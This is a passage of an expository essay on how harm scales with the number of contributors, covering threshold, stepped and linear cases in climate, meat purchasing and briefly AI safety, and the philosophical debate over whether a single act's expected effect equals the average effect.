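# Continuous and threshold-shaped harm in climate change and AI catastrophe

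## How harm can depend on the number of contributors

A collective harm is a bad outcome that many people's acts produce together. Climate change is the usual example, because billions of people burn fossil fuels and the damage depends on the total. Philosophers and economists who study such harms want to know how much harm a single contribution does, which depends on how the harm grows with the number of contributions. Some harms grow a little with each contribution. Others stay level over many contributions and then jump, and some, including human extinction, can happen only once. The same question arises for acts that make a harm smaller or less likely.

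In *The focus on emissions*, the philosopher John Broome estimates that emitting one tonne of carbon dioxide shortens human life by about four hours, added up over everyone in the world. He also cites an economic estimate of $185 for the damage a tonne does. Both figures are averages, and Broome calls his own very rough. No one will ever find out what a particular tonne does. Cancelling a trip might prevent a hurricane a century from now, steer one onto a worse track, or change nothing that matters.

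In *Do I Make a Difference?*, the philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Whether he has sold 7, 13 or 23 chickens makes no difference to the farm. When he has sold 25, he orders another crate, and the farm raises and kills 25 more.

Suppose a researcher spends a year on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The work might slightly reduce a risk that many other people are also working to reduce. It might be what keeps a safeguard from failing, or it might make no difference because the safeguard would have held or failed anyway. It is hard to say even what kind of relationship exists between the amount of safety work and the amount of harm.

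### Four shapes

A harm function, H(k), gives the total harm when there are k contributions. Biologists and economists use the same kind of function for goods. For example, *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* (De Jaegher, 2020) uses an "impact function", which relates the amount of a shared benefit to the number of individuals who cooperate. For contributions that reduce harm, H falls as k rises, and the arithmetic below applies with the sign reversed.

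The table compares four harm functions. In each, 100 contributions together do 100 units of harm.

| Shape | H(k) | 1st adds | 25th adds | 60th adds | 100th adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | k | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rising curve | k²/100 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.19 | 1.99 |
| Repeated steps | 25 for every full 25 contributions | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Single step | 0 below 60, 100 from 60 on | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

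If a butcher ordered from the farm after every sale, harm would follow the straight line. On the rising curve, each contribution does more harm than the one before, so the harm from the first is a poor guide to the harm from the rest. A butcher who orders by the crate produces the repeated steps. Kagan illustrates the single step with a fishing village whose lake restocks itself unless the villagers take more than some unknown number of fish, in which case the fish population crashes.

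A threshold is a level of total contributions at which the outcome jumps. Kagan calls harms with a threshold triggering cases, in which most acts change nothing but reaching some number of acts changes a great deal. Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* defines the term more loosely. It requires only that there is some number k such that the outcome is worse if at least k people act than if fewer do, and it allows that every additional act might make things worse. By that definition, even harm that rises in a straight line is a triggering case, with a very small step at every contribution. Linear and stepped harm then differ partly in step size, and the important quantity is the size of each step relative to the contributions that lead up to it.

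Real harms may not fit any single row of the table. De Jaegher thinks S-shaped functions are realistic, where each early contributor adds more harm than the one before and each late contributor adds less. He uses a single step instead, partly because S-curves are hard to handle mathematically. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, combines a straight line with a step. In his model, each unit of emissions cuts brings the same benefit, but each country suffers an additional large loss if the world's combined cuts fall short of a threshold.

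### Marginal and average effect

The marginal effect of a contribution is the difference it makes given k others, H(k+1) − H(k). The average effect is the total effect of all n contributions divided by n, (H(n) − H(0))/n. The average effect is 1 in all four rows of the table, although 99 of the 100 marginal effects in the bottom row are zero.

This follows from a simple identity. Add up the marginal effects from the first contribution to the last:

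[H(1) − H(0)] + [H(2) − H(1)] + … + [H(n) − H(n−1)] = H(n) − H(0)

The harm added by each contribution is the total harm after it minus the total harm before it. When these differences are summed, the intermediate totals cancel, leaving the harm with all contributions minus the harm with none. If most contributions add less harm than the average, some others must therefore add more, by exactly enough to make up the shortfall.

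People who doubt that small acts matter sometimes overlook this. The philosophers Ewan Kingston and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who hold that individual emissions never make a difference, compare them to molecules of oil in an engine. Oil lowers the chance that a part will fail, but they find it implausible that one molecule lowers it by one part in 10²⁵. Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020) that the first molecule may well do far less than that, but that later molecules would then do far more, as the identity implies.

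Chappell also makes a stronger claim about greenhouse gases. He argues that because we cannot know how many molecules are already in the atmosphere, an uneven curve makes no difference in expectation, and the expected harm from one more molecule is exactly the average harm per molecule. The identity alone doesn't establish this, because it guarantees that large marginal effects exist somewhere along the curve but doesn't determine how likely any particular act is to fall there.

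A person also cannot claim the average effect as the effect of his own act. Kagan gives an example that goes back to Derek Parfit, whose 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* shaped much of this debate. Five people together save 25 lives, though four would have been enough. The average effect is five lives per person, but the fifth person's marginal effect is zero because the other four are there. If he credits himself with five lives, he will think he is justified in staying, even when he could have left to save someone else who will otherwise die.

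### Expected effect

People rarely know how many others will contribute, so they rarely know their own marginal effect. They can still work out an act's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, uses the example of a gun with one loaded chamber out of several. Someone who points it at a person and pulls the trigger will probably hurt nobody, but the expected harm is still serious.

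Let K be the unknown number of other people who contribute. The expected effect of one more contribution is then

E[H(K+1) − H(K)]

where E stands for taking the expected value. Written out, this is the sum, over every possible k, of the probability that K equals k times the marginal effect H(k+1) − H(k).

With 99 other people, K can be anything from 0 to 99, so the expected effect is an average of the same 100 marginal effects that are summed in the identity, each weighted by the probability of that value of K. The average effect gives each one a weight of 1/100. On a straight line the weights make no difference, because all the marginal effects are equal, but on any other shape they can matter a great deal. With the single step at 60, the expected effect is 1, the same as the average, if every value of K from 0 to 99 is equally likely. It is 10 if K is equally likely to be any number from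 55 to 64, and zero if K is sure to lie between 70 and 90. On the rising curve the weights matter less, but someone who expects about 80 other contributors should still put the effect of one more at 1.61 rather than at the average.

K counts both early and late contributors. A contribution is pivotal if the outcome would have been different without it, and it need not be the one that reaches the threshold. If exactly 60 people contribute, each of them is pivotal, because the harm would not have happened if any one of them had not contributed. If 61 contribute, nobody is pivotal, because the harm would still happen without any given person's contribution.

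The formula also assumes that one person's choice doesn't change what the others do. Venkatesh stresses that this assumption often fails. He uses Bernard Williams's case of George, a scientist offered a job in chemical weapons research who knows that another scientist will take it if he refuses. Filling the post may well trigger a large harm, but it will be filled either way, so George's expected effect is zero. Philosophers call this pre-emption, and it can't be detected from the shape of H.

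### The gap

With a single step the formula becomes very short. Let B be the size of the jump and T the threshold. The gap is the distance between the threshold and what everyone else contributes, T − K. One more contribution changes the outcome only if the gap is exactly one, so its expected effect is

B × P(T − K = 1)

where P stands for probability. A person may be unsure of T, of K or of both, but only the difference between them enters the calculation. Where contributions vary in size, as emissions do, a contribution of size s changes the outcome if the gap is above zero and no larger than s.

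De Jaegher's model shows how widely this probability can vary. In one of his examples, predators catch their prey only if enough of them join in to encircle it. Suppose there are seven animals, four are enough, and each of the other six joins independently with probability p. The seventh is pivotal when exactly three of the others join, which has probability 20p³(1−p)³. This is about 31 percent at p = 0.5, but only about 1.5 percent at p = 0.9, because the others will almost certainly manage without help. If all seven join, the average effect is a seventh of the catch, or 14 percent. The seventh animal's expected effect is more than twice that average at p = 0.5 and about a tenth of it at p = 0.9.

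### A jump in the outcome and a jump in its probability

Even when a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, its probability can change gradually, so a contribution can matter without being certain to tip the outcome. In Barrett's model, damage jumps at a threshold. But when countries are uncertain where the threshold lies, expected damage is a continuous function of their cuts, and each further cut lowers it a little.

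In Brown and Kroll's experiment, reported in *Avoiding an uncertain catastrophe*, the equivalence is exact. Six players could pay into a common fund, and they could lose the rest of their money if the fund fell short. In one version, the chance of loss fell in a straight line from certainty at $0 to zero at $120. In another, the players were certain to lose if the fund fell short of a threshold set at random between $0 and $120. Below $120, an extra $2 lowers the chance of loss by one in sixty in either version. The versions differ only in hindsight, when someone who learns where the hidden threshold was can tell whether a given $2 mattered, which it usually didn't.

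Climate economists also model risk as increasing gradually, without assuming a threshold. In *Environmental Catastrophes*, Besley and Dixit let the probability of a catastrophe in any one year rise with the level of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. A flood or drought is a discrete event, but the risk of it increases gradually. The risk of a single AI catastrophe could increase in the same way.

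The probability of harm can rise smoothly overall and still barely change over some ranges. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) write in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that researchers agree dangerous climate thresholds exist but are highly uncertain where they lie. They cite a range of 350 to 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide for the collapse of the large polar ice sheets. For someone who thinks every value in that range is equally likely and no other value is possible, each further part per million within it adds half a percentage point of risk, and the same increase outside it adds nothing.

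### Why an act that changes nothing is a problem

Consequentialism is the view that acts should be judged by their results. It easily explains why a factory owner acts wrongly if he pours poison into a stream and kills a girl in the village below, because she would have lived if he hadn't. Kagan contrasts this with a case in which thousands of factories release toxins from tall smokestacks, and the wind scatters them so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. Together the factories make many people ill, but each owner can say, apparently truthfully, that one molecule more or less makes no difference to anyone's health.

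This is awkward for consequentialists in a way that other objections to their view are not. The pollution seems wrong precisely because of its results, yet consequentialists, who are concerned only with results, seem unable to condemn any of the acts that cause it. Venkatesh calls such situations inefficacy cases and points out that they trouble people who aren't theorists too. Most of us think we ought to join collective efforts to make things better, and also that it matters whether joining would change anything.

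In some of these cases, one person's contribution may make a difference after all. Climate change will continue whatever one person does, but it comes in degrees, and that person's emissions may affect the degree. Chappell's *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) also describes the mistake of treating a tiny chance of a huge effect as no chance at all. Philosophers still dispute whether every contribution has a chance of mattering. Barnett's *No Free Lunch* lists Parfit and Kagan among those who hold that even very small contributions always have some chance of making a difference that matters, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Julia Nefsky among those willing to grant that some have no such chance. For triggering cases, Kagan argues that a person who does not know where the threshold lies should expect his act to do about as much harm as the average one.

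## The view that an expected contribution equals the average one

Peter Singer made this argument before Kagan, in a 1980 passage that *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) quotes. Singer supposes that for every 10,000 vegetarians there is one fewer 20,000-bird chicken unit. He has no idea what the true figure is and doesn't think it matters, because if we judge acts by their likely consequences, a certainty of saving ten chickens a year is worth as much as a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000.

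Norcross (2004) gives a numerical example in *Puppies, Pigs, and People*. Suppose 250 million Americans each eat 25 chickens a year. If one person gives up chicken, the industry won't respond. If they all do, it will raise about 6.25 billion fewer birds a year. Somewhere in between there must be a group large enough for the industry to respond to, and Norcross guesses 10,000 people. Each such group spares 250,000 chickens a year, and one person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a group, so his expected effect is 25 chickens a year, the number he used to eat. If the industry responded only to groups of 50,000, his expected effect would still be 25, because his chance would be five times smaller but the number of chickens at stake five times larger. Norcross also argues that a 1 in 10,000 chance is large enough to matter. He points out that the oxygen masks on a given plane are far less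 likely than that to save a life in a given week, and we would still be outraged if an airline knowingly flew without working ones.

He allows one exception. Someone who was certain that fewer than 10,000 people would ever give up chicken would have no chance of making a difference. But he adds that if vegetarianism is spreading, even a convert who doesn't complete a group makes the group complete sooner. For example, if 5,000 people a year give up chicken, the industry cuts production every two years. One extra convert makes each later cut come 1/5,000 of a year sooner, which spares 50 chickens every two years, or 25 a year. This result depends very little on chance, but it assumes that the industry reacts as soon as a group is complete. If the industry reviews production once a year, the extra convert matters only when a group is complete at a review because of him, so he again has a small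 chance of a large effect.

### The butcher

Kagan works through the argument with a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. A customer who knew how many had sold since the last order would know whether his purchase would change nothing or condemn another 25 birds. Real customers don't know the count, so as far as each can tell, he has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, which comes to one chicken in expectation.

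He doesn't need to know the size of the crate. If the butcher orders T chickens after every T sales, the customer has a 1 in T chance of adding T chickens to the order, so the expected addition is still one chicken. (Here T is the number of sales between orders, not the position of a single threshold as before.) The argument works only if the butcher orders roughly as many chickens as he sells. Kagan thinks he does, because a butcher who kept ordering fewer would run out, and one who kept ordering more would be left with more and more rotting meat.

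Middlemen don't necessarily change the result either. Suppose the butcher buys from a supplier, who orders from the farm only when shops have asked for 40 crates. A purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering a request for a crate, and that request has a 1 in 40 chance of triggering an order for 1,000 birds. The customer therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding 1,000 birds, so the expected effect is still one bird.

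Kagan goes on to explain that every customer makes a difference if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, and otherwise none does. Suppose 67 people buy a chicken on a given day. The butcher orders two crates, and he would also have ordered two if only 66 people had come, so nobody's purchase made a difference. This includes the 50th customer, who triggered the second order, because the next person would have triggered it if he had walked past. Now suppose 75 people buy a chicken. The butcher orders three crates, but he would have ordered two if any one of them had stayed away, so the first customer makes as much difference as the last.

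A purchase therefore makes a difference only when the number of people who buy that day (the day's cohort) is an exact multiple of 25, whatever the customer's place in the queue. On the day with 67 sales, someone who went by places in the queue would count two triggering customers out of 67 and put his expected effect at three quarters of a chicken, when his actual effect was zero. Kagan still arrives at 1 in 25, because he thinks a customer without special information must treat all 25 possible remainders as equally likely. The number is the same as before, but the new reason for it matters a great deal for harms that have only one step.

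### The general formula

For the simplest kind of triggering case, with one trigger, Kagan gives the expected value of a single act as

(1/n)(B + g/n) + ((n−1)/n)(0 + g/n)

Here n is the number of people who act, B is the total extra harm their acts cause, and g is the total extra good. Each act produces g/n of the good whether or not it triggers the harm. With probability 1/n it also triggers all of B, and with probability (n−1)/n it does no harm. The expression simplifies to B/n + g/n. Kagan says the result is negative because B is greater than g, but this follows only if B enters the sum as a negative amount.

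Suppose each of 25 customers gets 1 unit of pleasure from his chicken and each chicken suffers 10 units of harm. Then n is 25, g is 25 and B is −250. The formula gives (1/25)(−250 + 1) + (24/25)(1) = −9.96 + 0.96 = −9, which is one customer's pleasure minus one chicken's suffering. If the harm comes in five equal steps instead of one, each trigger causes one fifth of B, but the chance of being a trigger is 5/n, so the answer is the same.

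The moral conclusion can hold even if the 1/n estimate is quite inaccurate. Hedden notes that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating 100 chickens, consequentialists should object to buying a chicken even if the purchase adds only about a hundredth of a chicken in expectation.

### No special information

Kagan's argument applies only if the agent has no special information about his chance of being in a cohort of the critical size. Kagan imagines a customer who is given proof that his shop orders more chickens only when sales reach a multiple of 25, and that exactly 66 other people will buy one today. The customer would be the 67th buyer, so he can buy a chicken without adding to anyone's suffering. Kagan accepts that consequentialists would then have no objection to the purchase, apart from side effects such as encouraging others.

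If the callers had said 74, the purchase would have added 25 chickens, so information can raise the expected effect as well as lower it. A customer who knows he is about to get a call, but not what he will hear, should still expect his purchase to add one chicken, because it has a 1 in 25 chance of adding 25 and otherwise adds none.

Kagan thinks such calls almost never come. Budolfson objects that we often know enough about a supply chain to put the chance of triggering anything far below 1 in T. Hedden replies that even people in the industry couldn't say roughly where the thresholds are, let alone how close total demand is to one of them.

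### Why repeated steps give the average

Having "no special information" is a weak basis for a probability, since knowing nothing doesn't by itself make all remainders equally likely. There is a better argument for repeated steps, and it works even if the customer knows quite a lot.

Let K be the number of other people who buy. One more purchase changes the order only if K + 1 is a multiple of T, so the expected effect is

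T × P(K + 1 is a multiple of T)

and this equals one if the probability is 1/T. Take a customer who knows the shop well. He thinks about 212 other people will buy today, and his uncertainty follows a bell curve around that number. Another customer, at a similar shop, expects about 224, where one more sale would complete the ninth crate. The table gives each customer's expected effect, in chickens, for crates of 25. The standard deviation measures the width of the curve, and about two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the middle.

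| Standard deviation of K | Curve centred on 212 | Curve centred on 224 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 4.99 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a standard deviation of 2, the expected contribution depends on where the curve is centered. Once the standard deviation reaches 20, which is still less than one crate, the curve's position no longer matters. The curve then covers several multiples of 25, so shifting it makes one of them less likely and the next one more likely.

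The argument also works for distributions other than a bell curve, as long as the probabilities of the possible totals rise to a single peak and then fall. Compare the values of K at which one more sale triggers an order (24, 49, 74 and so on) with the values that leave some other remainder (such as 10, 35, 60 and so on). The two lists alternate along the number line, so the differences in probability between neighbouring values mostly cancel. The lists' total probabilities can differ by no more than M, the probability of the single most likely value of K. Every remainder therefore has a probability within M of 1/T, and the expected effect is within T × M of one. When T is 25 and no value of K has a probability above 0.2 percent, a purchase adds between 0.95 and 1.05 chickens in expectation.

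Wójcik (2013) proves a similar result for continuous quantities in *How fast increasing powers of a continuous random variable converge*, while studying Benford's law, a pattern in the leading digits of many data sets. The result concerns the fractional part of the quantity after it is divided by the distance between steps. If the divided quantity has a single-peaked distribution, the probability that its fractional part falls in any given set differs from the probability under an even spread by at most half the height of the peak. Doubling the distribution's width halves this maximum difference.

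Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, criticize the threshold argument but reach the same answer for a burger chain that slaughters its own steers. A steer yields 4,560 burgers, or 4,104 if the chain loses a tenth to waste, and the chain rounds up to whole animals. Each burger then has a 1 in 4,104 chance of causing another steer to be slaughtered, and that chance is the same for any plausible number of customers. They conclude that someone who eats a burger every Friday for thirty years is still highly unlikely ever to make a difference to a steer. That seems overstated, because he eats about 1,560 burgers, which gives him a chance of nearly one in three. His expected effect is 0.38 of a steer, which equals the amount he ate.

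Real supply chains don't have evenly spaced steps. In *Counting Your Chickens*, Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) accept that the chance isn't always exactly 1 in T, but they defend something close to Kagan's conclusion without that assumption. They start from an agricultural economics estimate that if shoppers across the United States buy a million extra chickens, farmers raise about 760,000 more. The increase is smaller than a million partly because the extra demand raises the price, so other shoppers buy less. The average effect of buying one chicken is therefore about 0.76 of a chicken.

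They then ask how far a single purchase could fall below that average. If every total between 9 and 10 billion chickens a year were equally likely, the expected effect of one purchase would be the extra production between those two totals divided by a billion, however jagged the path from one to the other. For other distributions they prove a lower limit:

E₁ ≥ E_N/N − b × t

E₁ is the expected effect of one purchase and E_N that of N purchases. N extra purchases never add more than b × N chickens in expectation. For a single-peaked distribution, t is the probability that total demand falls in the most likely stretch of N values. Isaacs and colleagues use a bell curve centred on 9.6 billion with a standard deviation of 10 million, and set N to a million and b to 2. This makes t about 0.04, and the lower limit on E₁ is 0.76 − 0.08 = 0.68 chickens. They don't mean the figure to be taken literally.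 But a consumer would have to know national demand remarkably well for the expected effect of one purchase to be as small as, say, a thousandth of the average.

The reasoning so far assumes that the positions of the thresholds are independent of demand, and Hedden describes how that could fail. If a producer keeps sales well away from any threshold, a customer who knows neither the sales figure nor the threshold could still be confident that the two are far apart. Hedden sees little reason to expect this in an industry with many independent producers, none of whom controls total output. I find no comparable reassurance when a single organisation manages the harm, so any correlation between thresholds and demand would have to be checked case by case.

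### Why a single step is different

When harm can jump only once, a wide distribution no longer helps, because it lowers the probability at that step and there are no other steps where the probability could rise.

If Kagan's fishing village has 100 villagers and the fish population crashes when 60 or more take an extra fish, a villager is pivotal only if exactly 59 others take one. If he expects about 59 others to do so, with a standard deviation of 5, his chance of being pivotal is 8 percent. With a standard deviation of 20, it is 2 percent. If he expects about 80, with a standard deviation of 5, it is around 1 in 85,000.

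Kagan's formula would put the probability of being decisive at 1/n when there are n people and one threshold. Budolfson points out that the formula assumes this figure. It rests on the idea that if n people act and the harm occurs, one of them triggered it, and each is equally likely to have done so. This treats the person whose act reached the threshold as decisive, a mistake Kagan corrects in the case of the butcher. The correction doesn't undermine the formula there because the thresholds recur, but it does in the village. If 70 people take an extra fish, one of them was the 60th, but none was pivotal because the other 69 would still have been enough to cause the harm.

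A chance of 1/n can still be right, but it needs its own justification. One possible justification is that nobody knows where the threshold is. If n villagers will take an extra fish, and the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n, each has a 1/n chance of being pivotal. But that assumption is a claim about the lake, and the evidence might contradict it. Suppose a biologist tells the village that the threshold is somewhere from 40 to 60, with each number equally likely. If 50 people take a fish, each has a 1 in 21 chance of being pivotal, more than twice the 1 in 50 that the formula gives. If 70 people take a fish, none of them has any chance of being pivotal.

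Allan Gibbard's early version of the argument, which Budolfson also quotes, includes a premise of this kind. Gibbard discusses people who cheat by using gas when they should be saving it, and he too divides the likely effect of many cheats by their number. But he does so on the condition that the system is likely to be under strain even if everyone cooperates, which is evidence about how near the threshold is.

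In the other possibility, which Kagan mentions in a footnote, each person has a fixed 1/n chance of triggering the harm regardless of what others do. If exactly one of 100 switches is connected to a bomb and nobody knows which, each person who flips a switch has a 1 in 100 chance of setting off the bomb, however many others flip theirs. The result would be different if each switch had its own separate 1 in 100 chance of setting off the same bomb, because somebody else might set it off anyway. If the other 99 switches were all flipped, the chance that none of them set off the bomb would be about 37 percent, so flipping the last one would add only about 0.37 of a percentage point to the risk.

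### Infinitely many switches

Somebody in the village could be pivotal, even if nobody can tell who, but Hedden describes a case in which nobody could be. There are infinitely many people, one for each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each has a switch. Everyone spends eternity in heaven if only finitely many people flip their switches, and in hell if infinitely many do.

By Hedden's definition this is a triggering case, with an infinite threshold. But adding or removing one flip never changes whether the number of flips is finite or infinite. Each person therefore has no chance of making the outcome worse, and no reason based on expected value to leave the switch alone. Each act has zero effect here, and no series of single additions ever reaches the threshold. With finitely many people, the effects of single acts would add up to the total harm, so at least one would have to be nonzero.

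Hedden concludes that consequentialists can't condemn the harmful act in every triggering case. He thinks they can live with this, since infinities are strange and we have no settled conviction that flipping the switch is wrong. He compares the case to a puzzle by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which each person holds a slice of apple instead of a switch. Eating it gives her a small pleasure, and whatever the others do, the outcome is slightly better if she eats, but if they all eat, they all go to hell.

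## The view that evidence about the threshold can make the expected effect negligible

Kagan's customer doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold that day. Budolfson argues that real people usually know more than this, and often enough to be confident that no threshold is near, mainly because supply chains contain buffers. A buffer is slack, such as routine surplus stock, that absorbs small changes before they affect the outcome. If a supermarket ends every week with some unsold chickens, one more sale leaves it with one fewer to get rid of and doesn't affect the farm. Budolfson concludes that the expected effect of one purchase is usually closer to zero than to the average effect.

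### The T-shirt seller

His main example is a man called Richard, who makes paper T-shirts in his basement and sells them online. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of every month. For many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, and a neighbour buys the leftovers cheaply to burn in a stove. If Richard sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month, and otherwise he will print 20,000 again. The paper is so thin that any remaining shirts fall apart within the month, so no stock carries over.

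A purchase changes production only if exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt that month, in which case it adds 5,000 shirts. The expected effect is one shirt only if the chance of exactly 18,000 other sales is 1 in 5,000. Anyone who has seen Richard's records knows the chance is far lower.

How much lower depends on how unsure the buyer is about sales. Suppose his uncertainty follows a bell curve centred on 15,000. A standard deviation of 500 fits the records, since it puts about 95 percent of the probability between 14,000 and 16,000. The table gives the expected number of shirts that one purchase adds, for this curve and for wider ones. In the last column, Richard instead prints another 5,000 shirts at every 5,000 sales (after 13,000, 18,000, 23,000 and so on).

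| Standard deviation of sales | One step, at 18,000 | Steps every 5,000 sales |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.00000006 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 2,000 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| 3,000 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Budolfson is plainly right in the top row, and repeated steps would hardly help there, because the buyer's uncertainty spans less than the distance between steps. In the lower rows, the two columns differ. With repeated steps, the expected effect settles at one shirt. With a single step, it peaks when the standard deviation equals the distance to the threshold, here 3,000 sales, and then falls as the probability spreads over totals where a purchase has no effect.

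Budolfson says that a buffer's reliability matters more than its size, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose Richard had a smaller business that sold 1,400 to 1,600 shirts, printed 2,000, and printed 500 more if sales passed 1,800. His buffer would be a tenth as large, but a purchase would still add only 0.00000006 shirts on average, because expected sales would still be six standard deviations below the threshold.

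The figure is so small partly because a bell curve gives almost no probability to very unusual months. If a buyer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the usual pattern will break down, and that every total from 10,000 to 20,000 would then be equally likely, the expected effect of his purchase is about 0.005 shirts, roughly 80,000 times the figure in the top row. That is still very little, but nearly all of it comes from the chance that the records will stop being a good guide.

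In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Chappell argues against Budolfson that we can be confident a threshold is far away only if consumption is stable or predictable, and that social movements can disrupt consumption patterns. Someone considering giving up factory-farmed meat for moral reasons should be especially unsure how many other people are about to do the same.

A long record without change can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Isaacs and colleagues discuss a fictional sandwich chain, invented by the philosopher Andrew Chignell, that orders a million chickens a month as long as it sells between 19.9 and 20 million sandwiches. It orders 5,000 fewer chickens if sales drop below that range, and another 5,000 fewer for each further drop of 100,000 sandwiches. Sales have stayed within the range every month for ten years. Isaacs and colleagues still calculate that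 buying 20 sandwiches, or one chicken's worth, adds more than 0.08 of a chicken in expectation. The figure dropped below 0.001 only when they assumed the buyer was more than 99 percent sure that sales would be between 19.92 and 19.98 million sandwiches.

### An invalid argument and an unsound one

Budolfson uses Richard's business to attack reasoning he finds in Singer, Norcross and Kagan. In the version he calls invalid, you know that some of a large group of n people will act, but not how many, and you know the total effect they would have if they all acted. You conclude that your own act has an expected effect of 1/n of that total.

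The argument is invalid because its premises can be true while its conclusion is false. Suppose 5,000 people might buy a shirt in addition to the first 14,000 customers. If they all did, sales would reach 19,000 and Richard would print 5,000 more shirts. A customer doesn't know how many of the 5,000 will buy. Both premises are true here, but the conclusion that his expected effect is one shirt is too high by a factor of about 16 million.

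You can repair the argument by adding the premise that you have no further evidence that bears on your expected effect. Budolfson allows that someone who knew only the average effect might reasonably use it as an estimate. But he calls the repaired argument unsound because the added premise is false, since people generally do have further evidence. For example, Richard's customer has years of sales figures.

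Consequentialists often answer that as the chance of making a difference falls, the size of the difference rises. Budolfson replies that this helps only if the size rises in proportion. He would replace 1/n with the actual probability of triggering the effect, which depends a little on how many people are involved and much more on how far the current total is from the next threshold (the gap). He is right about this. His criticism doesn't defeat the argument from repeated steps, however, because that argument requires more than ignorance. The buyer's uncertainty must cover several steps, and Richard's case has only one step, well outside the likely range.

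It is also unclear what the example shows. Under the rule as Budolfson states it, Richard would print 20,000 shirts next month even if he sold none this month. His existing customers as a group therefore have no effect on production, so their average effect is also zero. Richard would presumably cut back if sales collapsed, but then the example needs a lower threshold, and a customer's expected effect has to include the chance of being pivotal at that threshold.

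In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), Chappell builds a general reply on this kind of observation. He compares B, the number of people who would have to change their behaviour to use up a buffer, with C, the number who would change it if morality required them to. If B is larger than C, the people who would change can't make a difference even together, so consequentialism is not at fault for implying that each of them shouldn't bother. If C is at least as large as B, Chappell sees no reason to be especially confident that the buffer will hold.

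That last step does not follow, because one person's expected effect depends on what the others will do, and C measures only what they would do if they were convinced. Ten thousand people might be willing to do what morality requires while good evidence shows that most of them won't, perhaps because they have never thought about the question. Chappell's comparison works better as a defence against the charge that consequentialists who each follow their own theory would together bring about a result they all deplore.

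### Knowing that a buffer exists and knowing where it ends

Hedden accepts that a customer who knows all about Richard's business has almost no expected effect, and he thinks the same is sometimes true in real life. If nobody produced food, for example, everyone would starve, but a person who doesn't farm does nothing wrong, because he knows the food supply is nowhere near the point where his absence would matter. But Hedden denies that ordinary shoppers are in a similar position.

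He first replies that buffers move the thresholds further apart but do not remove them. A wholesaler who can sell spare meat to a pet-food company, for example, will tolerate a larger fall in demand before ordering less. Kagan never assumed that the thresholds were close together. A shopper who learns only that buffers exist learns very little about where the next threshold is.

McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, reach the same conclusion by asking what happens to the slack. Sometimes it has to run out before anyone reacts, as when an egg producer refills a local warehouse only once it is nearly empty. The warehouse then works like Kagan's crate, on a larger scale. Sometimes the slack is waste that would cost too much to eliminate, and it stays the same whether demand is high or low. Isaacs and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary shops. One orders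 the number of chickens it expects to sell, and the other orders a thousand more. The second shop wastes far more, but both adjust their orders to sales in the same way, so a purchase has the same expected effect at either.

Visible waste could even be a sign that a threshold is close. As McMullen and Halteman point out, a shop that throws away a lot of meat may have been ordering too much and may be about to cut back.

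Budolfson has a stronger reply than pointing to waste, which is that the steps can be too small to make up for their rarity. He argues that ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford, and that when conditions are bad they may feed the herd less rather than shrink it. Even if one purchase somehow moved the price of cattle by a cent, the number of animals would change by much less than the averaging argument needs.

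Hedden answers that this holds at most in the short run. A rancher who earns less this year has less to spend on cattle next year. Some people who would have gone into ranching won't, and some ranchers will switch to raising sheep for wool. McMullen and Halteman add that most producers absorb a loss, and only those already close to giving up respond. In a competitive industry, prices tend to fall until some producers are in that position, so competition keeps somebody near a threshold.

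Norcross points out another limit on buffers in *The Impotence of the Causal Impotence Objection*. He supposes that 50,000 people would have to give up chicken before the industry made a cut matching the consumption of only 10,000. Each person would then have a fifth of the effect he originally estimated. But the industry would have used up much of its buffer by then, so the next cut should come after fewer people gave up chicken. To absorb four fifths of every fall in demand, the buffer would have to grow without end.

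### Signals lost on the way

Budolfson also thinks that a longer supply chain makes a single purchase less likely to affect production. Each link has its own slack, so the effect of the purchase will almost certainly vanish before it reaches the producer. Isaacs and colleagues agree, but they imagine a case where shops report their orders by carrier pigeon and wholesalers pass them on by skywriting, and each method works one time in ten. Only one purchase in a hundred then affects the farm, but a million purchases also have only a hundredth of the effect they would have had if every order got through. So if large numbers of purchases do change production roughly in proportion, single purchases must affect it often enough to account for that change.

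Budolfson's electricity example raises the same issue. He rewrites Norcross's argument about chicken to be about 250,000 power users, and he expects readers to find the result absurd. He says that the saving from one household switching off its lights disappears among the insignificant digits when the company adds up its meter readings.

Rounding doesn't have that effect on the expected value. Suppose the company rounds total use to the nearest 1,000 units. Saving one unit will probably leave the rounded total unchanged, but it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lowering it by 1,000. Rounding creates evenly spaced steps, and the household's expected effect is negligible only if the household already knows the total to within much less than 1,000 units.

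### What better evidence would show

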